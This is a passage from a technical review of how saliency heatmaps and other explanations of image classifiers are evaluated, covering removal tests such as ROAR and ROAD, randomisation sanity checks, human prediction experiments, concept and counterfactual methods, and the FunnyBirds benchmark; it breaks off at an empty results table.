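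Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model in ROAR differs from the original. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may carry the same information. A drop is therefore better evidence that the pixels were informative than no drop is that they were useless. Hooker and colleagues hope to detect duplicated information by a sudden drop in accuracy once the last pixels carrying it are removed.

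Even a drop can have little to do with the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of birds. These are the accuracies after retraining:

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither pattern contains any information about a classifier, but the rectangle is a much better explanation by ROAR's standard. It can remove the whole bird, whereas scattered missing pixels can usually be inferred from the pixels around them.

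Blurring a heatmap can therefore improve its score, even though it cannot add information about the network. Song and colleagues blurred heatmaps from several methods. This lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR result, in 76 of 81 comparisons, though many of the differences were small. Before any blurring, the smoothness of the heatmaps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

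This may explain part of the 2018 ranking. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the picture. These two methods may have ranked highest because they identified the evidence better, or only because they removed more compact regions. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of each method's heatmaps next to its ROAR score, but they don't advise abandoning ROAR.

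### Filling the holes less visibly

Retraining creates another problem because the shape of a hole can reveal the label. If a heatmap outlines a ship accurately, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a ship-shaped hole, and the new network can learn to recognise ships by that shape. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 images from only the black-and-white masks that marked which pixels a heatmap would remove. With one method's masks, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

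ROAD ("remove and debias") makes removed pixels harder to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5, before noise. Where several missing pixels touch, the program solves their equations together.

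To test ROAD, Rong and colleagues ranked eight heatmap methods twice, first removing the most important pixels first and then removing the least important first. A good method should do well in both tests, making accuracy fall quickly in the first and slowly in the second. When the removed pixels were filled with a constant value, the two rankings had a correlation of about zero. One version of SmoothGrad came last of four related methods in one test and first in the other. With ROAD's fill, the correlation rose to about 0.6.

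The new fill also made retraining largely unnecessary. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were, up from 0.15 and 0.09. Without retraining, testing one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes. ROAD can also then test the original network, which answers the objection that retraining tests a different one.

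ROAD also has weaknesses. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, blurring the heatmaps improved ROAD results in 78 of 81 comparisons. Averaging neighbouring pixels also works best for small gaps, because it turns a large hole into a smooth smear that still doesn't look like a real photograph.

Domeniconi and colleagues point out that ROAD uses only the heatmap's ranking of the pixels. A heatmap with one intense spot and another that marks the whole picture almost evenly get the same ROAD score if they rank the pixels identically, although a viewer would interpret them very differently.

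Even so, ROAD did better in those tests than Average Drop, a widely used alternative. Average Drop multiplies the picture by the heatmap, so that only the marked regions stay bright, and measures how much the classifier's score falls. A heatmap that marks everything gets a perfect result because it leaves the picture unchanged. The composite measure ADCC adds a penalty for marking too much and a check for consistency.

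Domeniconi and colleagues got good scores on both measures with a meaningless heatmap that had the value 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four networks, including the more recent Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny. ROAD correctly gave the same heatmap a low score. Average Drop also agreed least with the correct answer on synthetic pictures where that answer was known.

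### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) altered the network instead of the picture in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They had noticed that an edge detector, which uses no network, can produce pictures strikingly similar to some heatmaps. A heatmap that looks right might therefore have little to do with the classifier.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests in which a heatmap should change if it depends on what the network learned. The weight test starts with a trained Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet. It replaces the weights with random numbers one block of layers at a time, working back from the output through 17 blocks, and recomputes the heatmap after each block. The label test trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, so it can only guess on new pictures. It then compares this network's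 heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided Backprop failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop's heatmap by Grad-CAM's. The heatmaps these two methods produced for a bird hardly changed even after the researchers had randomised the whole network.

When the researchers kept the plus and minus signs in the Integrated Gradients heatmaps, the correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The heatmaps stayed similar if the researchers ignored the signs, and the outline of the bird remained visible through several blocks of random weights.

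The outline survives because Integrated Gradients gives zero to every pixel that matches the baseline. With a black baseline, the shape of a handwritten digit on a black background therefore appears in the heatmap even if the gradients are pure noise. An analyst who saw this heatmap could easily believe that a network trained on random labels had learned to recognise the digit.

Failing the weight test is strong evidence against a method, because a heatmap that stays the same for any weights cannot explain what those weights do. Passing is much weaker evidence in a method's favor, because a program that drew random dots each time would also pass. A heatmap can also depend on the weights without ranking the pixels well. Plain gradients, for example, pass the test but did no better than a random ranking in ROAR. Adebayo and colleagues present the tests as a check to run before using a method,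 not as a final verdict. Researchers have also applied the weight test to example-based explanations.

### Is the randomisation test sound?

Critics argue that even a failure may result as much from the pictures as from the method. An ordinary photograph of one bird contains little else for a heatmap to mark, whatever the network's weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that combined several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and Guided Backprop now passed. Their heatmaps marked the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network.

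This shows that Guided Backprop's heatmaps can depend on what a network has learned, so the 2018 result doesn't show that the method always fails. But that doesn't make the method reliable for ordinary photographs, where its heatmaps looked the same when the network had random weights.

A method may also pass the weight-randomization test for the wrong reason. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make the network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier. A gradient heatmap could then change only because it has become noisier. The paper also notes that the test's outcome depends on how the researcher chooses the random weights.

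Researchers still use the test on newer networks, sometimes with too much confidence. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the heatmaps of a new vision transformer changed greatly when its weights were randomised, and says this suggests that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result shows that the heatmaps depend on the weights, but it doesn't establish that they highlight the regions the network uses.

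### Metrics that disagree

A score is of little use if another reasonable score gives the opposite answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined this problem with tools psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire gives consistent results. They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and compared four heatmap methods and an edge detector.

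One of their metrics is the average fall in the score $f$ over $L$ removal steps, where $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ steps:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\big]$$

In the example with four patches, the better heatmap gets (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.8)/5 = 0.56 and the other gets 0.40. The researchers calculated this with the most important pixels removed first and with the least important removed first. The other metric removes one pixel at a time, puts it back, and calculates the correlation between each pixel's importance in the heatmap and the fall in the score when that pixel is removed.

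These metrics can legitimately disagree, for example when two regions carry the same evidence, like the husky's ears. Marking both regions doesn't improve a heatmap's correlation, but it does improve the heatmap's result when pixels are removed cumulatively, because the classifier's score falls once both regions are gone.

Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order for each picture. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the order is always the same and 0 if it is no more consistent than chance. A low alpha means the method with the best average may not be the best for a particular picture.

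One study found that faithfulness metrics could be unreliable for individual heatmaps, that their scores varied widely between pictures, and that different metrics did not measure the same underlying property. Filling in removed pixels with random colours instead of the average colour could also change the results. Unreliable scores for individual heatmaps matter most to someone who has to act on a single one, such as a doctor looking at one scan, because published scores are nearly always averages over many pictures. The study used one small network, so its results don't show how serious the problem is for larger ones.

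### A breast MRI study from 2026

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested how much such choices matter for a medical vision transformer. They used 1,022 MRI samples, each showing one breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They split them by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. A pretrained transformer, DINOv3, processed each scan slice by slice, and a second transformer combined the slices. The classifier was right 57% of the time.

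The researchers compared seven heatmap methods. Two show only attention weights, one from the last layer and the other (Attention Rollout) combined over all layers. Grad-SAM, GMAR and Gradient Attention Rollout combine attention weights with gradients. The other two methods are Grad-CAM and HiResCAM.

For the deletion test, they removed patches in steps of 5% and recorded the classifier's confidence. They tried four ways of removing a patch. Three replaced it with a constant, which was either an extreme black, an extreme white or the lowest brightness in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the patch inside the transformer so that it takes no part in the calculation. It needs no fill, and Poolpol and colleagues consider it the most principled of the four. These are the deletion scores, where lower is better:

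| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest brightness | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the methods scored about the same as a random order, and close to 1/3, the confidence of a classifier that guesses among three labels. The patches probably disrupted the network so badly that it hardly mattered where they were. With attention masking, the best methods beat the random order by 0.176, so a researcher who had used only black patches would have wrongly concluded that none of the heatmaps was informative.

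The choice of fill for the removed patches mainly changed how clearly the test could separate good heatmaps from bad ones. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout did better than the other methods in the table with every fill, although with black their lead was too small to mean much. These two swap places depending on the fill, but they are never more than 0.01 apart, which is well within the margin of error. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on how the patches are removed, which is a broader claim than their table supports. GMAR is missing from the table above because the paper gives two different scores for one version of it with attention masking, 0.412 and 0.445.

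The ranking of the top two methods also depends on the measure, and the differences are again small. With attention masking, Grad-CAM had the better insertion score (0.637 against 0.621), while Gradient Attention Rollout was better over the first 30% of deletions (0.110 against 0.117).

HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM, although it was designed to correct Grad-CAM's errors in convolutional networks. Grad-CAM's heatmap for a malignant case was more diffuse than those of the other class-specific methods. If deletion favours smooth heatmaps, as ROAR does, the diffuseness could have helped Grad-CAM, but the study didn't test this.

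Attention-only and gradient-based methods are also hard to compare because attention weights are the same whichever label the user asks about, while Grad-CAM produces a separate heatmap for "malignant" and for "benign". To compare them on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient-based method's heatmaps over the three labels. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random, and that of Gradient Attention Rollout worsened from 0.336 to 0.409. The two attention-only methods scored 0.407 and 0.413. Much of the gradient-based methods' advantage therefore came from producing a separate heatmap for each label. This is useful to a doctor who asks why the system said "malignant", but it doesn't show that gradients are better than attention at finding important patches in general.

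Poolpol and colleagues recommend comparing the two groups separately, using attention masking for transformers, and testing heatmaps quantitatively before clinicians interpret them. Looking at the heatmaps was not enough in their study. In the malignant case they show, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, but their scores differed considerably. The study used one modest classifier and 116 test samples, so it is better evidence about how to run these tests than about which method to choose.

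### Other tests on current networks

Changing the fill can have a larger effect than in the MRI study. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, compared four networks on maps of silicon wafers that show which chips are defective. When they replaced the removed pixels with zeros, a small vision transformer explained by Attention Rollout had a deletion score of 0.211. Three other networks explained by Grad-CAM, including Swin-Tiny, scored between 0.432 and 0.525. When they blurred those pixels instead, the order reversed.

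Each network in this comparison had its own explanation method, so the deletion scores depend on both the network and the method. A network that is less confident initially can also get a lower area under the deletion curve even if its heatmap is no better. When Jia and colleagues explained all four networks with RISE, all four scored about 0.1, which suggests that most of the original gap came from the explanation methods. They conclude that faithfulness depends on the network and the way pixels are removed as well as on the heatmap method.

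Some comparisons are less fragile. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, tested ten methods on four networks and three datasets. They normally blacked out the pixels, but report the same trends with blurring, random noise and other fills. A result that holds for several fills deserves more trust than one from a single fill. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind a heatmap, which would at least let readers see which choices a result depends on.

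Elisha and colleagues also argue that deletion measures only whether a region supports a label such as "husky", while a user may want to know why the label is "husky" and not "shih-tzu". A heatmap that covers the whole dog can get a good deletion score without identifying any difference between the breeds. They therefore propose removing the regions that supposedly favour one label over another and measuring how much the second label's probability rises relative to the first's. If the dog's blue eyes are the reason for choosing "husky", hiding them should make "shih-tzu" more likely relative to "husky", while hiding features that the two breeds share should make little difference.

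## Whether heatmaps help people predict the classifier

Removing pixels can show whether a classifier relied on a region, but not whether people learn anything from the heatmap. To measure that, Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk, let them study a classifier's answers with or without heatmaps, and then asked them to predict its answers for new pictures. Heatmaps helped a lot in one of the three tasks, a little in another and not at all in the third.

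### How the experiment worked

Each participant worked with one classifier that chose between two labels. In each of three sessions, they studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. They could look back at the five studied pictures during the test, so the results depended less on memory. About 240 people per task passed the attention checks, or roughly 30 in each of eight groups.

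Six groups studied the pictures with heatmaps, each from a different method. A baseline group saw only the pictures and the answers. The utility of a method compares the two:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who studied with the explanation}}{\text{accuracy of people who studied without it}}$$

Both accuracies are averages over the three sessions. A utility of 1 means that the explanation made no difference. The highest possible utility depends on the baseline group's accuracy, which averaged 61.6% for huskies and wolves and 75.2% for leaves. Perfect predictions would therefore give utilities of 1.62 and 1.33, respectively.

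The test pictures had no heatmaps, so people could use only what they had learned from the earlier pictures. Nothing on the screen revealed the answer, whereas the class numbers did in the tests by Davoodi and colleagues.

The eighth group saw a control heatmap, which marks the conspicuous parts of a picture without using the classifier. Any overlay might help people simply by making them look more carefully, but this group showed no such gain, with a utility of 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 in the three tasks. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than no explanation, but differences of three or four points between groups of 30 could easily be due to chance.

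Each group consisted of different people. An earlier study, *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), tested the same people first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for some of their improvement. That study also found that people's ratings of an explanation didn't predict how well it helped them work out what a model would do with an altered input.

### Three tasks with different results

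The first classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, like the one that Ribeiro and colleagues built. Half of its answers in the experiment were wrong, so someone who simply named the animal would score 50%. The second classifier sorted leaves into two plant families that lay people can't distinguish by shape, and seems to have relied on the veins or the edges. The third was a standard ResNet-50 that often confused two ImageNet classes, kit fox and red fox. Again, half of its answers were wrong. These are the utilities:

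| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

In the last session with huskies and wolves, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 84.1% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9% in the baseline group. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also improved predictions significantly. For leaves, plain saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave significant improvements, although Grad-CAM and occlusion scored only a few hundredths lower. No method helped with the foxes.

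Plain saliency tied for last on the task with huskies and wolves but tied for first on the one with leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that this depends on the size of the image area the classifier relies on. Saliency maps break up a large area such as snow into scattered dots, which makes it hard to recognise, but they can pick out a leaf's veins. Grad-CAM's soft blobs cover the snow well but are too coarse to show veins. This explanation fits how the methods work, but with so few tasks it remains a guess.

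### Faithfulness did not predict usefulness

Colin and colleagues then looked for a property of the heatmaps that would explain these results. They first tested faithfulness, measured by the deletion score, but it didn't predict utility. If anything, the methods that helped people least with huskies and leaves had some of the best faithfulness scores. Insertion and a third faithfulness measure predicted utility no better.

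They find this alarming because researchers design new methods to improve these scores. But deletion scores depend heavily on how the pixels are removed, so the result could mean either that faithfulness doesn't matter to people or that the scores measure it badly.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, separated these possibilities by setting the correctness of the explanations themselves. They showed 200 people artificial curves, each with a hidden peak or valley that determined its label. A heatmap marked a stretch of the curve that overlapped the true feature by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike. People practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the labels of 20 more, where guessing would give 50%:

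| Overlap with the true feature | Predictions correct |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

So correctness matters when it varies this much. The result for the drop from 100% to 85% was inconclusive, which suggests that small differences in faithfulness between real methods could easily go unnoticed in an experiment the size of the one by Colin and colleagues. The evidence is indirect, because Baer and colleagues used curves instead of photographs and simulated the classifier.

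Even with perfectly placed heatmaps, many people's accuracy stayed close to chance, and only 14 of 51 could name the pattern. The heatmaps showed them where to look, but they had to work out for themselves that the classifier's answer depended on the direction of the bump.

### Where the network looked and what it saw there

Colin and colleagues explain the fox result in the same way. A heatmap may correctly mark a fox's ears without showing whether the network responded to their shape, size or colour. This matters a great deal when the evidence for both labels is ears, but little when it is snow for one and grass for the other.

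To test this idea, they cut out the regions that each heatmap ranked highest and measured how similar these looked between the two classes, using a metric that approximates human judgement. Heatmaps helped less when the regions looked more alike. Over all 18 combinations of method and task, the published values give a correlation of about −0.76.

This is weaker evidence than 18 independent data points would be, because the six values for each task share a classifier, a set of pictures and a baseline group. If the baseline group for foxes was unusually good, all six fox utilities would be too low. The claim that heatmaps fail when the classes look alike rests on only three tasks, and heatmaps failed in just one of them.

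The fox task also differed from the others in ways besides similarity. The classifier's errors may not follow any rule simple enough to learn from 15 pictures, in which case no explanation would have helped.

These differences disappear within a single task, and the correlation is still strong for huskies and wolves, at about −0.97 over six methods. But low similarity in this task may simply mean that the heatmap marked the right place, the background. A heatmap that highlights the background will mark snow for one label and grass for the other, which look different, while one that misses it will mark parts of two similar animals.

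Colin and colleagues also suggest that heatmaps may stop being useful above some level of similarity, but their numbers don't show such a threshold. The regions marked by Integrated Gradients on leaves had a similarity of 0.411, higher than for any method on foxes, yet those heatmaps significantly improved people's predictions. A better test of the idea is to give people the missing information and see whether they improve.

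### Concept explanations

TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, measures how much a named concept affects a label. The user collects pictures of the concept, such as snow, and some random pictures. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer, and the direction $v$ that points from the random pictures towards the snow pictures becomes the concept direction. The classifier's sensitivity to snow for a particular picture is then

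$$S = \nabla_h f \cdot v$$

where $\nabla_h f$ is the gradient of the label's score with respect to the activations $h$. With a gradient of (3, −1) and a concept direction of (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity is 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8, so a little more "snow" would raise the score for "wolf". TCAV reports the share of a class's pictures for which this number is positive.

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of and collected pictures for. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, instead extract concepts automatically. Their method works in four steps:

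1. It cuts many crops from the pictures to which the classifier gives a certain label, whether or not the label is correct, and records the activations for each crop in a table $A$.
2. It splits the table into two smaller ones without negative numbers, $A \approx UW^\top$. The columns of $W$ are the concepts, and $U$ lists how strongly each crop contains each concept.
3. It randomly weakens the concepts and measures how much of the variation in the classifier's score comes from each.
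4. It shows the crops that contain each important concept most strongly, and a heatmap of where the concept appears in the picture.

For example, if two concepts are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), a crop with the activations (3, 1, 2) contains the first with strength 1 and the second with strength 2. If the score were the second strength plus three times the first, and both strengths varied equally, the first concept would account for 90% of the variation in the score. When a concept's crops seem to have little in common, the method can split the concept using an earlier layer.

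In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap doesn't explain why. CRAFT found two concepts, which Fel and colleagues interpret as dirt and the ski pants that people wear to shovel snow. CRAFT supplies only crops and heatmaps, so viewers have to name the concepts themselves.

Fel and colleagues put CRAFT through the same prediction test and compared it with the original groups. They also tested ACE, an older method that groups image segments by their activations, and a version of CRAFT without heatmaps:

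| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap for the task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, crops only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, crops and heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped most with huskies and wolves, where heatmaps already worked, and did not help with foxes. Heatmaps were thought to fail on foxes because they show where the network looks but not what it sees there. Either CRAFT's concepts did not convey what the network saw in the foxes, or that explanation of why heatmaps failed was wrong.

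The version without heatmaps shows people pieces of training images, so it is partly an example-based explanation. With huskies and wolves, it did about as well as the best heatmap.

A later experiment casts doubt on how well CRAFT's results hold up. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, repeated the protocol with 465 people to test a concept method of their own. It finds the few features that are enough to reproduce the classifier's answer, then blurs parts of the picture until it finds a region that one of these features depends on. People see boxes around such regions. The utilities were:

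| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

With huskies and wolves, people who saw CRAFT's explanations averaged 60.5% in the experiment by Geng and colleagues and 94.5% in the one by Fel and colleagues. Geng and colleagues showed every method's output as boxes to make the comparison fair, which may have removed much of what made CRAFT useful, though the pictures and participants also differed. In both studies, the researchers' own method did best, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

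The two fox tasks can't be equally difficult either. The baseline group scored between 84% and 89% in the new experiment, compared with about 60% in the original. That left VisionLogic little room for improvement, so its score of 0.98 is only weak evidence about the missing "what".

*ConSim* (2025) proposes a cheaper version of these tests that replaces the person with a language model. The language model reads about the classifier's answers and the concepts behind them, then predicts further answers. This makes it practical to compare many methods, but a language model may learn from explanations that confuse people, or fail to learn from explanations that help them.

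### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image can show which property mattered to the classifier without naming it. For example, if the classifier changes its answer from "kit fox" to "red fox" when only the ears shrink, the viewer can see that ear size mattered.

The difficulty is in making the change visible. The obvious method is to adjust the pixels until the label changes, but neural networks can usually be fooled by changes too small to see. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, therefore adjust a short code $z$ from which an image generator $G$ reconstructs the picture:

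$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \nabla_z f(G(z))$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The program repeats this step until the score $f$ reaches a chosen value. Because every image comes from the generator, the changes tend to look like real differences between pictures. When a network misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 0, the method gradually lengthened the top-left stroke until the network classified it as a 6.

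*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such images help people. Its classifier could run backwards, so it could make the images without a separate generator. The classifier turns a picture into features $z$ and computes the score $w \cdot z + b$. Adding $\alpha w$ to the features raises the score by $\alpha\, w \cdot w$, and running the network in reverse turns the new features into a picture. For example, with $w = (1, 2)$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the score rises by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5.

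The pictures showed two kinds of invented animal, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which are built from eight blocks and differ in the position of their legs. Sixt and colleagues also made colour and block shape partly predictive of the kind of animal, and changed one attribute at a time to check how the classifier responded. The background and the animal's posture had no consistent effect.

They compared three displays. One group saw counterfactual images, and another saw concepts from a method similar to CRAFT's. The baseline group saw a plain grid of 50 pictures sorted by the classifier's score. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier, so guessing would give 50%. After exclusions, 192 of the 240 participants remained. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

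| Attribute | Relevant? | Plain grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | No | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | No | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Counterfactuals did not significantly outperform the grid overall, but they made the colour bias much easier to find, and that is the kind of subtle fault users would want an explanation to reveal. They did less well on the background, because its colour also shifted slightly in the images. The shift was less than a tenth as large as the change in leg position, but some people noticed it and concluded that the background mattered.

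Concepts misled people in this test. Four in five of those who saw them wrongly thought the background was relevant. The display highlighted regions of the image, and one participant complained that the highlighting always covered at least the whole animal, which could point to colour, shape or posture. Concepts therefore had the same weakness as heatmaps. The researchers had expected this and chose overlapping attributes partly to reveal it.

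The grid is a demanding baseline because it already shows people examples with the classifier's answers. It let people compare many pictures at once, while the baseline group in Colin and colleagues' study saw only five per session. Even that group improved with practice on the leaves, from 70.1% to 78.6%, so people can learn a good deal from seeing what a classifier does with a range of pictures.

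Newer methods try to prevent irrelevant changes. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) lets the user switch a named concept on or off. Its generator then redraws the relevant regions and is designed to leave the rest unchanged. If this works, people should make fewer mistakes like the one about the background.

### Training examples in prediction tests

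Few researchers have tested whether training examples help people predict a classifier, and those who have usually combined them with heatmaps. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) showed 64 people 12 similar training images for each test picture, along with the classifier's results on those 12 images. The classifier had recognised the cat or horse correctly in six and made a mistake in the other six. Half the participants also saw heatmaps on these images, but nobody saw one on the test picture.

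People with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the results, compared with 55.1% for people with examples alone. The improvement was only just significant (p = 0.045). Both groups greatly overestimated how often the classifier would be right, and they predicted fewer than half of its mistakes. The heatmaps changed what people paid attention to. Parts of the animal, such as legs and ears, made up 84% of the features they mentioned, compared with 55% without heatmaps. Contrast and lighting may also have affected the classifier, but a heatmap can't mark them.

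Everyone in that study saw examples, so it doesn't show what the examples contributed. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) included groups that saw none. Participants predicted which of two labels ResNet-50 had given a picture. For each picture, a program selected two training images from each class that would lead a simulated learner to the network's answer. People were right 55.0% of the time with both these examples and heatmaps, compared with 49.8% with neither.

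Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the network would classify images as they would. They predicted 85.3% of its correct answers but only 32.5% of its errors. With explanations, they predicted 78.9% of its correct answers and 44.0% of its errors. Heatmaps helped people predict errors for classes they knew, while examples helped them predict correct answers for unfamiliar classes.

Two thirds of the network's answers in the experiment were wrong. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, the explanations would improve their overall accuracy only where the network was wrong more than about 36% of the time. The explanations were visible during the test, and the program had chosen the examples to lead to the network's answer. People may therefore have inferred the answer from the explanations without learning how the network works. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem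 by hiding explanations during the test.

The best choice of examples may also differ from person to person. Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *I-CEE*, first asked each user to label some pictures, and used the answers to estimate which visual concepts that user could already apply. Their program then selected training images on which it predicted that the user and the classifier would disagree, and showed them with heatmaps. In experiments with 100 people, users predicted the classifier's answers significantly better with these images than with examples chosen by the method of Yang and colleagues. The comparison shows that the choice of examples matters, but it doesn't show whether examples teach people more than heatmaps do.

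## Testing faithfulness where the right answer is known, and what is proved impossible

Nobody can tell whether a heatmap is correct without knowing what the classifier relied on, and for ordinary photographs this isn't known. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that the correct explanation depends on the network as well as the picture. Some researchers have therefore built pictures or networks for which they know at least part of the correct explanation. Others have proved that some attribution methods can't be used to answer certain questions reliably, whatever the picture.

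### Planted answers

One way to test heatmaps is to add the evidence for the label to each image. Domeniconi and colleagues put circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Only the shape is connected with the label, so a network that labels these pictures accurately should be using the shape, and a good heatmap should mark it.

Knowing what was planted in the pictures still doesn't establish what the network uses. A network might recognise a triangle by one corner, and a heatmap that marked only that corner would be correct but get a poor score. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that planted answers are trustworthy only with handcrafted models, whose rule the researcher has written. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes such a model for images, a formula based on features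 such as the area of a region. The right answer is then certain, but a formula may have little in common with the trained networks that people want explained.

### FunnyBirds

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, kept the trained network and measured the right answer from its behaviour. They rendered cartoon birds with five removable parts, choosing from 4 beaks, 3 eyes, 6 wings, 4 feet and 9 tails. These parts give 2,592 possible species, of which they picked 50 at random. The dataset has 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds.

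To measure how much a beak matters, the program renders the same bird without its beak and records how far the network's score falls. In removal tests on photographs, the altered pictures are unfamiliar to the network. Hesse and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly removing up to five parts from the birds in half of the training pictures. If the remaining parts fitted several species, the network learned to treat all those species as correct.

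The program has to convert different kinds of explanation into the same form before they can be compared. For a heatmap, it adds up the values inside each part. For ProtoPNet, it draws a box around each matched region and gives the box a value based on the similarity score and the prototype's weight for the label. LIME's display shows only which regions matter, so the program can list the important parts but can't rank them.

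The benchmark measures three things, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Correctness compares the explanation's ranking of the parts with the measured one. If $\rho$ is the average rank correlation, the score is $(1 + \rho)/2$, so 0.5 means no relationship.
- Coverage is whether the parts marked as important are enough to keep the label, and whether removing them changes it. Explanations lose points for marking parts that hardly affect the score. Hesse and colleagues call this completeness, but it has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the score.
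- Contrastivity is whether explanations for two different species highlight the parts that belong to each. Guessing would give 0.5.

For example, suppose removing the tail, wings, beak, feet and eyes lowers the score by 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. A heatmap that ranks the wings above the tail but gets the rest right has a rank correlation of 0.9, which gives a correctness of 0.95.

### Results for 24 combinations

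Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. These are some of the results:

| Network and explanation | Coverage | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
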